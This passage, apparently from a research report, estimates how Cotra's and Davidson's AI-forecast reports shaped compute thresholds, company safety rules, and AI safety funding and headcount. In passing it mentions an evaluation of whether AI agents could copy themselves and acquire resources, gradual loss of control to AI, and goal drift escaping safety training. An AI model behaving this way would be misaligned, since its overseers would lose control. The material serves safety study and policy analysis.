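If Cotra influenced law, it was most likely through rules based on how much computation a developer uses to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, guard it against theft and report serious incidents.

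Neither law cites research for its number, so the only test is whether the numbers resemble hers.

| Amount of training computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 10²³ |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 (2023), estimated by Epoch | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Executive Order 14110 threshold | 10²⁶ |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | about 10²⁸ |
| Cotra's short-horizon anchor | 10³⁰ to 10³³ |

Both thresholds are below all of Cotra's anchors. The American one is a hundredth of her lowest and a ten-thousandth of the bottom of her short-horizon range. The gap doesn't rule out her influence, because a regulator who wanted early warning might set a threshold well below the level at which AI becomes transformative. But a simpler explanation is that officials wanted to cover the best existing models, or only the next generation, which would have required no view on when AGI would arrive. The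 European threshold is slightly below the estimated training compute of GPT-4, the best model available in late 2023, and the American one is about five times that estimate.

The laws also leave out an important part of Davidson's framework because they count operations rather than effective compute, which rises when algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch estimated, a model as good as one that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 would take only about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, far below the European threshold. The Act allows the European Commission to change the threshold in response to better algorithms, so its drafters understood the problem. They could have learned about it from OpenAI's 2020 study of algorithmic efficiency, which the British discussion paper cites and which Cotra had also relied on.

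Policymakers had other reasons to pay attention to computation, including OpenAI's 2018 chart. Buchanan's paper for CSET, *The AI Triad*, explained to national-security readers why computing power matters in August 2020, a month before Cotra's draft. Buchanan later became the White House's special adviser on AI and was working there when Biden issued the order. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $55 million to get started in 2019. The foundation may well have helped bring computation to American officials' attention, but through a grant it made before Cotra finished her report.

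Open Philanthropy also funded the RAND Corporation, a large American think tank. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in drafting the executive order, and that Open Philanthropy had given it more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Even if the reporting is right, it doesn't show that anyone at RAND used the forecasts. RAND had plenty of other concerns about AI. One was protecting models from theft, which developers need to do whatever their timelines. The British discussion paper cites a forthcoming study on this by Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, which RAND later published.

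Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who had reviewed the British paper, argued in 2024 that such thresholds were a poor guide to risk because the relationship between computation and capability keeps changing. Cotra and Davidson tried to model this change, while the laws set a fixed number and left it to officials to update.

### Paul Christiano's part

Officials can learn a report's ideas by talking to someone who worked on it, which citations would not show. Paul Christiano is the person most likely to have passed on ideas this way. Cotra consulted him for the biological anchors report, and in 2023 he sat on the eight-member panel that reviewed the British discussion paper.

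The UK government cited his essay *What Failure Looks Like* to describe how people might gradually lose control of society to AI systems without any developer intending it. Four footnotes in the same document refer to a study by ARC Evals (later METR), a group within the research centre he had founded. Its researchers had tested whether AI agents could copy themselves and acquire resources, and officials used the study as evidence of what such agents could and couldn't yet do.

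None of this has to do with the date Cotra forecast. Christiano had been writing about AI risk and the speed of takeoff for years before she posted her draft, and she drew on his thinking. If he persuaded British officials of something, it may have been an idea she got from him. The panel also included Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI hype, and the government noted that panel members had "only provided comments for consideration". In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's new AI Safety Institute. His career is good evidence that governments wanted people from this circle, but he would have been an obvious choice even if Cotra had never written her report.

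### Vance and *AI 2027*

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others that draws indirectly on Cotra's and Davidson's reports.

Vance's comments show that he knew of *AI 2027* and was perhaps somewhat concerned, but they don't show a change in policy. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if things got out of hand. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might carry on if the United States stopped. *AI 2027* describes a similar dilemma, in which competition with China keeps American leaders from slowing down, but the argument was also familiar in Washington. The administration had revoked Biden's order before *AI 2027* came out.

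Even if Vance had acted on the scenario, it would be hard to give Open Philanthropy's reports much credit, because he read a story about the next few years that he could follow without Cotra's estimates for the brain or Davidson's percentages.

### Google DeepMind's safety plan

A citation with more direct consequences appears in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), whose first author is Rohin Shah. The paper separates dangers to work on now from those to leave until more evidence is available. One of the dangers it leaves for later is goal drift, in which a model reasons so extensively while in use that it changes its own concepts and then its goals. Safety training might no longer restrain such a model.

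One reason they gave for waiting was that Cotra had identified meta-learning, or learning how to learn, as a skill in which AI would probably lag far behind people for a long time. Her horizons help explain the lag, since a system may need long, and therefore expensive, training examples to show how well it learns.

This comes closer to a decision based on one of the reports than any of the government citations do. Yet the DeepMind team used Cotra's report as a reason to expect slow progress on a particular skill, and didn't cite the date she forecast when explaining the decision. They also judged that existing models' reasoning was much too weak to cause goal drift, and that current designs give up some capacity for long chains of reasoning so that training can run in parallel. They also pointed to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. They would probably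 have postponed work on goal drift even without Cotra's report.

One of these supports has since weakened, because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, has verified a score of 98% on the first version. Shah's team had planned for this possibility by recommending that developers keep monitoring how well AI learns.

The team assumed only that the timing was uncertain. They wanted an "anytime" approach, which a developer could implement at short notice using current methods, and they examined trends in computing and data only as far as 2030. They quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) and the AI researcher Richard Sutton (2019) on the importance of computation. Moravec had been comparing computers with brains for decades before Cotra did.

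The citation isn't fully independent, because Open Philanthropy funded Shah's old research centre. But Google paid for this work, and its researchers had no obvious need to please the foundation. They seem to have cited Cotra because they found that part of her analysis useful.

### Davidson's advice and the companies' rules

The DeepMind team also expected that AI could speed up AI research, perhaps so much that new dangers would appear before anyone had prepared for them. They assumed that progress would have no large jumps as long as computation and research effort grew smoothly, but that it might speed up overall. Davidson had made the same distinction in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*. When they described the risk, though, they credited the idea of an intelligence explosion to a 2013 work by Yudkowsky.

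They proposed using AI for safety research too, so that it keeps up with capabilities research. They thought AI would at first help both about equally, because both involve running experiments and preparing data. If AI later helped capabilities research more, developers might have to invest more in automating safety work.

Davidson has put more weight on measurement and advance commitments. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, he and Daniel Eth urged AI companies to track how much AI was accelerating their own research, and to have safeguards ready before automating it fully. Two companies already had similar rules or adopted them soon afterwards. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework has a "critical" level for self-improvement, which a model can reach by helping to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The late 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy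 had a similar level for a model that could produce about two years' worth of progress in one year.

Anthropic measured AI progress in effective compute, the central quantity in Davidson's model. It estimated that the effective compute of the best models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, two years' growth in a single year would be a roughly thousandfold increase (35 × 35). The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, had already required new safety tests whenever effective compute rose fourfold. Doubling both the computation used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms, for example, would trigger new tests.

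Anthropic's staff didn't need Davidson's report to write the rule, though they probably knew the report, which came out eight months before the rule's first version. Tom Brown, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Danny Hernandez had combined computation and algorithmic efficiency into a single measure of effective compute at OpenAI in May 2020, before Cotra posted her draft. Anthropic's growth rate of 35-fold a year is also more than ten times Davidson's original figure, so the company evidently didn't take its numbers from him.

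Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025 and has worked on its safety policies, which lets the foundation's ideas reach the company more directly than through citations. But Anthropic had adopted effective compute as a measure well before he arrived.

AI companies also had commercial and strategic reasons to think about self-improvement. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI, and gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. In 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 or 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The UK government cited Davidson and this pitch in the same footnote to support a claim about growing leads, although Davidson had offered the claim as a warning and Anthropic was using it to raise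 money.

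## Effects on total money and people

If the reports persuaded outsiders to work on AI safety or fund it, the field should now have more money and people than it would have had without them. Both totals have grown very quickly since 2020, but they are a poor guide to the reports' influence because the counts cover different things in different years and the growth had several other causes. The totals do set an upper limit on how much money and how many people the reports could have attracted.

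### The money

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, has the best series of funding estimates for the early years. It quotes $9 million for 2017 from the Centre for Effective Altruism and $40 million for 2019 from 80,000 Hours, which counted only donors connected with effective altruism. Toby Ord guessed between $10 million and $50 million for 2020. Funding had probably grown several times over before Cotra posted her draft.

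For later years, McAleese added up grants from funders' public records. He counted only work on the dangers of advanced AI, such as human extinction, and left out research on fairness, privacy and disinformation. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest, continues the series with best guesses for each major funder.

| Year | Total | From Open Philanthropy | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
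| 2017 | $9 million | – | All AI safety spending, roughly estimated |
| 2019 | $40 million | – | Donors connected with effective altruism |
| 2023 | $80 million | 57% | Open Philanthropy and two smaller funds |
| 2024 | $111 million | 57% | Foundations, industry funds and a US government agency |
| 2025 | about $550 million | 72% | Main funders, best guesses |
| 2026 | about $1.8 billion | 56% | The same, expected for the full year |

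Most of the fivefold jump from 2024 to 2025 comes from a change in what people counted. For 2024, McAleese credits Open Philanthropy with $63.6 million. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the foundation gave $46 million in 2024 for technical AI safety alone. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for 2024, which also includes security and efforts to bring more people into the field, and $351 million for 2025 on the same basis. With these wider figures, the total for all funders a little more than doubled, from about $216 million in 2024 to about $505 million in 2025.

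Even the wider totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. McAleese estimated this at $32 million a year for four companies, which is probably far too low now. He also left out a cryptocurrency gift worth $665 million that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, received in 2021. The gift was about twice what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by the time he wrote, but the institute has passed on very little of it as grants.

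The foundation's share is somewhat higher than the table shows, because some of its money reaches the field through other funders. In 2022 it supplied about 40% of the budget of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals. It also contributed $5 million to a $20 million safety research programme at the US National Science Foundation.

### The people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the field grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Technical workers rose from 300 to 600, and those in policy, governance and advocacy from 100 to 500. McAleese made the 2025 estimate by listing organisations and judging from their websites how many people at each one worked on AI safety.

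An increase from 400 to 1,100 people in three years is growth of 40% a year. But the curves he fitted to his data rise by 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest, so some of the apparent growth since 2022 must come from a more complete list. If the fitted rates held for another year, the field would have had about 1,400 people in 2026, but nobody seems to have published a comparable count.

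The lists have some odd entries. Apart Research appears twice among the technical organisations, once with 10 people and once with 40. The non-technical list includes 15 people at Open Philanthropy and 25 at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, though a staff member at the centre commented that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another commenter thought McAleese had missed far more people than he had overcounted, because many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. McAleese agreed that he was really counting people at AI safety organisations.

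About 30% of the people on his 2025 lists work for organisations founded before 2020. The reports can't explain why those organisations exist, though the organisations could still have hired people who had read Cotra.

### Why the timing proves little

ChatGPT's release, the rise and collapse of FTX, and large changes in donors' wealth all happened in the same years as the reports. McAleese's count of technical staff starts rising quickly around 2020, and his revised count of policy and advocacy staff starts rising quickly around 2023. GPT-3 and ChatGPT could explain the timing of these increases just as well as the reports could.

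The foundation's largest increases came well after both reports. By McAleese's count, it gave $46 million in 2023 and $63.6 million in 2024, with no large jump in the two years after Davidson published his takeoff model. In 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion, with $352 million in August alone. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grants attributed the urgency to rapid progress in AI, systems that can write software by themselves, AI companies' revenue, and daily experience of using AI. The grant head also expected many new donors, and thought the field should grow before they arrived so that it could use their money well.

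Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, wrote in March 2026 that he had at first doubted that AI was as important as his colleagues thought. For several years, while working at the same foundation as Cotra and Davidson, he half expected progress to slow down, and each year it didn't. When Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith left in 2025, Berger said he had personally benefited a huge amount from their work. Still, if measured progress changed his expectations more than their reports did, it's hard to assume that the reports mattered more than progress to a donor who had never met any of the three.

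Donors' wealth is harder to treat as a separate cause, because much of it now comes from AI. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple who supply most of the foundation's money, gave $1 million to reduce AI risk about a decade ago, long before either report. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021. By November 2025 that stake was worth an estimated $500 million, and the couple had moved it into a non-profit vehicle. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be $400 million a year, from people who mostly became rich by building AI and don't need Cotra's forecast to persuade them that advanced AI is coming.

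### An estimate for outside donors

A before-and-after comparison therefore won't work. The alternative is to guess, donor by donor, how likely it is that the reports made the difference:

extra money = Σᵢ Gᵢ × pᵢ

Here Gᵢ is the amount outside donor i gave to AI safety in a year, and pᵢ is the probability that the money would not have gone to AI safety that year without the reports. The best year to use is 2025, the last for which funders have reported what they actually gave. The amounts below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and those for two of the smaller funds are rough yearly figures. All the percentages are assumptions.

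| Outside donor | 2025 giving | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF and Manifund | $26 million | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| **Extra money before deductions** | | **$0.9 million** | **$5.7 million** | **$24 million** |
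| Unpaid, or spent on other risks | | −$0.3 million | −$0.9 million | −$1.2 million |
| Giving that a late date postponed | | −$1.5 million | −$0.8 million | $0 |
| **Extra money** | | **−$0.9 million** | **$4 million** | **$23 million** |

The Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and the Survival and Flourishing Fund get low probabilities because they existed before Cotra posted her draft. The Long-Term Future Fund dates from 2017 and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, from 2019. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, began making grants in 2019. Longview gets a higher probability because it advises wealthy people who may have become interested in AI more recently and wanted a forecast before committing. Schmidt Sciences pays for academic research. AISTOF, which pools money from several donors for urgent projects, and Manifund,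 which lets people fund projects in public, both started in 2023.

Even 5% is a fairly high estimate, since no outside donor has named a grant it made because of either report. The high case assumes that the reports were decisive for one dollar in five from Longview's clients, which would be an unusually large effect for two long technical documents.

The first deduction removes an assumed 30% of the total in the low case, 15% in the middle case and 5% in the high case, for money that donors never paid or that went to other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving at 86%. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* says Longview directed over $50 million in 2025 across all catastrophic risks, so the $60 million is probably too high for AI alone.

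Unpaid promises would matter more in other years. McAleese counted about $32 million in AI safety grants from the Future Fund between February and August 2022. He left out later grants because many recipients had to return the money when FTX went bankrupt, and warned that even his figure could be too high. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion for health and for making society resilient to AI, but Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it paid out only $7.6 million in 2024. The foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and by the bulletin's estimate about $250 million of that will go to AI safety.

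The second deduction is for donors who held back money because a forecast of 2050 encouraged them to wait, as Yudkowsky complained it did. The assumed amount is 1% of outside giving in the low case and 0.5% in the middle case. Nobody has identified such a donor, but only a few would make the low estimate negative, so it isn't certain that the reports increased outside funding at all.

The amounts given are the same in all three cases, and the deductions change the result by less than $2 million. The range therefore comes almost entirely from the assumed probabilities, which make the high case about 28 times the low one before deductions. More accurate figures for the amounts given would hardly narrow the range. In the middle case, Longview's clients account for more than half of the extra money before deductions, so the most useful new evidence would be a few conversations with the largest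 donors among them about why they began to give.

The same calculation gives a larger figure for 2026, but this doesn't show that the reports have become more influential. The bulletin projects that outside donors will give about $790 million, including a large increase at Longview. With the same probabilities, and 2% for the new funders, the middle case before deductions grows from under $6 million to about $27 million. The reports haven't changed, and the probabilities should be falling, because a donor who can watch an AI agent do a day's work has less need of a forecast from 2020.

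The estimate also excludes any effect on the foundation's own budget. Raising its 2025 AI safety giving of $351 million by just over 1% would have added as much as the middle case for all outside donors combined, and raising it by 6.5% would have matched the high case. Any effect the reports had on the foundation's spending could easily have been larger in dollars than their effect on outside donors. The evidence for such an effect is also weak, since Cotra said the foundation was already acting on the assumption that AI might come soon.

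### An estimate for people

For people, the calculation is

extra people = E × s × (1 − r) − d

where E is the number who enter the field in a year and s is the share for whom the reports were decisive. Some of these people would have entered a little later anyway, and others took a job that somebody else would have filled. Together they make up the share r. Finally, d is the number of people a year whom a late date led to put off entering.

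| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants a year (E) | 230 | 300 | 500 |
| Reports decisive (s) | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| Would have entered later, or replaceable (r) | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Led to wait (d) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Extra people a year** | **about −1** | **about 1** | **20** |

The lowest figure for entrants is McAleese's growth of 700 people spread over three years. The middle figure adds replacements for the 10% of the workforce assumed to leave each year, and the highest allows for researchers he missed. All the other values are assumptions, though the middle value of s is probably close to the highest score a single report could have received in the foundation's 2023 career survey without appearing on its published list. The high case is close to what it would be if the reports had been decisive for everyone who named Open Philanthropy or Karnofsky's blog.

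The reports would have added three people to the field between 2022 and 2025 in the middle case and about 60 in the high case, which is still less than a tenth of the field's growth. Here too, most of the uncertainty comes from s, which varies 25-fold between the low and high cases, while the number of entrants only about doubles.

In the middle case, about three people a year enter because of the reports, but half of them would have entered later anyway or have displaced someone. Bringing a person in two years early still has some value, and may have a lot in a small field where colleagues wait months for a good hire. The estimate also gives every entrant equal weight, although people aren't interchangeable. If Cotra's report persuaded one person who went on to start a large organisation, that could matter more than 20 ordinary entrants, and a survey average would not show it.

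Displacement should have a high value because training programmes reject most applicants. MATS, a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, received 460 applications for its summer 2023 programme and accepted about 60. Coefficient Giving now puts MATS's admission rate at 4% to 7%. If one more person applies because of a report, the number of fellows stays the same unless someone pays for another place, though the fellows may be slightly better. A shortage of applicants probably limited the field more in 2020, when there were fewer programmes and less competition for places.

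### More money or a different mix

Funding for AI safety can also rise because donors move money from other causes. By McAleese's count, AI safety had received about 12% of all the money Open Philanthropy had given. In 2025 its share was about a third under the foundation's wider definition of AI safety. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) suggested that spending on AI and similar priorities was leaving less for global health, though its 2025 figures were rough and later data changed some of its conclusions.

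The squeeze on global health funding doesn't seem to have lasted. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that the foundation and its main donors would give $4.5 billion to global health charities between 2026 and 2028. They were increasing their AI and global health budgets at the same time, as one would expect of donors who had become richer and wanted to give faster. If a forecast had simply convinced them that AI mattered more than global health, they would probably have taken the money for AI from the global health budget.

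The mix of work within AI safety has changed too. The testing organisations METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute all date from 2023, and together they employ 100 of the 620 technical staff on McAleese's list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did mathematical work on idealised agents, is listed as having closed its technical programme in 2024. These changes could make a particular kind of research seem to be booming while the field as a whole grew more slowly. An obvious cause of the changes is that powerful models had become available to test.

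Forecasting is the area whose share of money and people the reports are most likely to have changed. Epoch, AI Impacts and the AI Futures Project have about 33 people on McAleese's two lists, or 3% of the field, and 25 of them work at Epoch. In 2026 Coefficient Giving reported a three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch, more than double its support over the previous four years. The grant would let Epoch roughly triple its capacity. Open Philanthropy's forecasts created some of the demand for Epoch's measurements, but the grant is the foundation's own money, so it doesn't count as money the reports attracted. If Epoch's staff would otherwise have done other AI safety work, the reports moved them within the field without enlarging it.

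### Staff time and the alternatives

The foundation doesn't appear to have published how much staff time the reports took. Cotra spent 14 months and Davidson a year or more, and both had help, so four years of staff time for the two reports is a reasonable guess. McAleese's rule of thumb is that an employee costs twice their salary, so at an assumed salary of $150,000, the reports would have cost about $1.2 million. If they took twice as much staff time, they would have cost $2.4 million. McAleese puts the foundation's average AI safety grant at $1.67 million, so by the first estimate the two reports cost less than one average grant.

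In the middle case, the reports attracted an extra $4 million from outside donors in 2025 alone, more than three times their cost. That ratio may overstate the benefit, because the donors might otherwise have spent the money on something just as good. In the low case, the reports cost $1.2 million and slightly reduced outside giving.

The closest comparison for the reports' effect on people is a training programme. MATS's summer 2023 programme cost less than $1 million for about 60 fellows. MATS says that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time on AI safety and security. At that rate, about 48 of the 2023 fellows would now work in the field, at a cost of about $21,000 each. Longterm Wiki's *Field Building Analysis*, a machine-written summary, puts the cost of a career change at between $5,000 and $40,000, depending on the programme. But these figures include everyone who went on to work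 in the field, many of whom would have done so anyway.

| Route | Cost | People for whom it was decisive | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2023, if decisive for 10% of fellows | under $1 million | 6 | under $170,000 |
| MATS, summer 2023, if decisive for 30% | under $1 million | 18 | under $56,000 |
| The two reports, middle case over five years | $1.2 million | 5 | $240,000 |
| The two reports, high case over five years | $1.2 million | 100 | $12,000 |

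The reports could have been several times better or several times worse than a fellowship, depending on a percentage that nobody has measured. The evidence for the fellowship is stronger, because one can count the fellows and ask where they went. A fellowship is also easier to repeat, whereas a second biological anchors report wouldn't have the same effect as the first. The first cohort of MATS, which grew out of a $250,000 grant in 2019, had five fellows, and the program now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each. For roughly what the two reports cost, the foundation could pay for another training course such as ARENA, which teaches engineering skills for alignment research and received about $1.04 million in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant record.

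These routes also overlap. Someone might read Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's report for a course, then do a fellowship, and then take a job at an organisation that Open Philanthropy funds. The course, the fellowship and the organisation could each include that person in their results, so adding the effects together would count them three times. It also isn't possible to say how much of the credit belongs to the forecast and how much to the course, because the course needs something for its students to read and the forecast would have reached fewer people without the course.

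Direct grants add far more money than the forecast reports do. In 2026 the foundation approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which is slightly more than all the outside donors in the estimate gave in 2025. A large grant doesn't guarantee good research, though, and the foundation named staff time as the main limit on its own impact. The scarcest people may be senior researchers, whom neither money nor a forecast can supply quickly. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the field has good ways to train young technical researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them, so a report that persuaded one experienced scientist to change fields in 2021 could have done more good than one that persuaded ten students.
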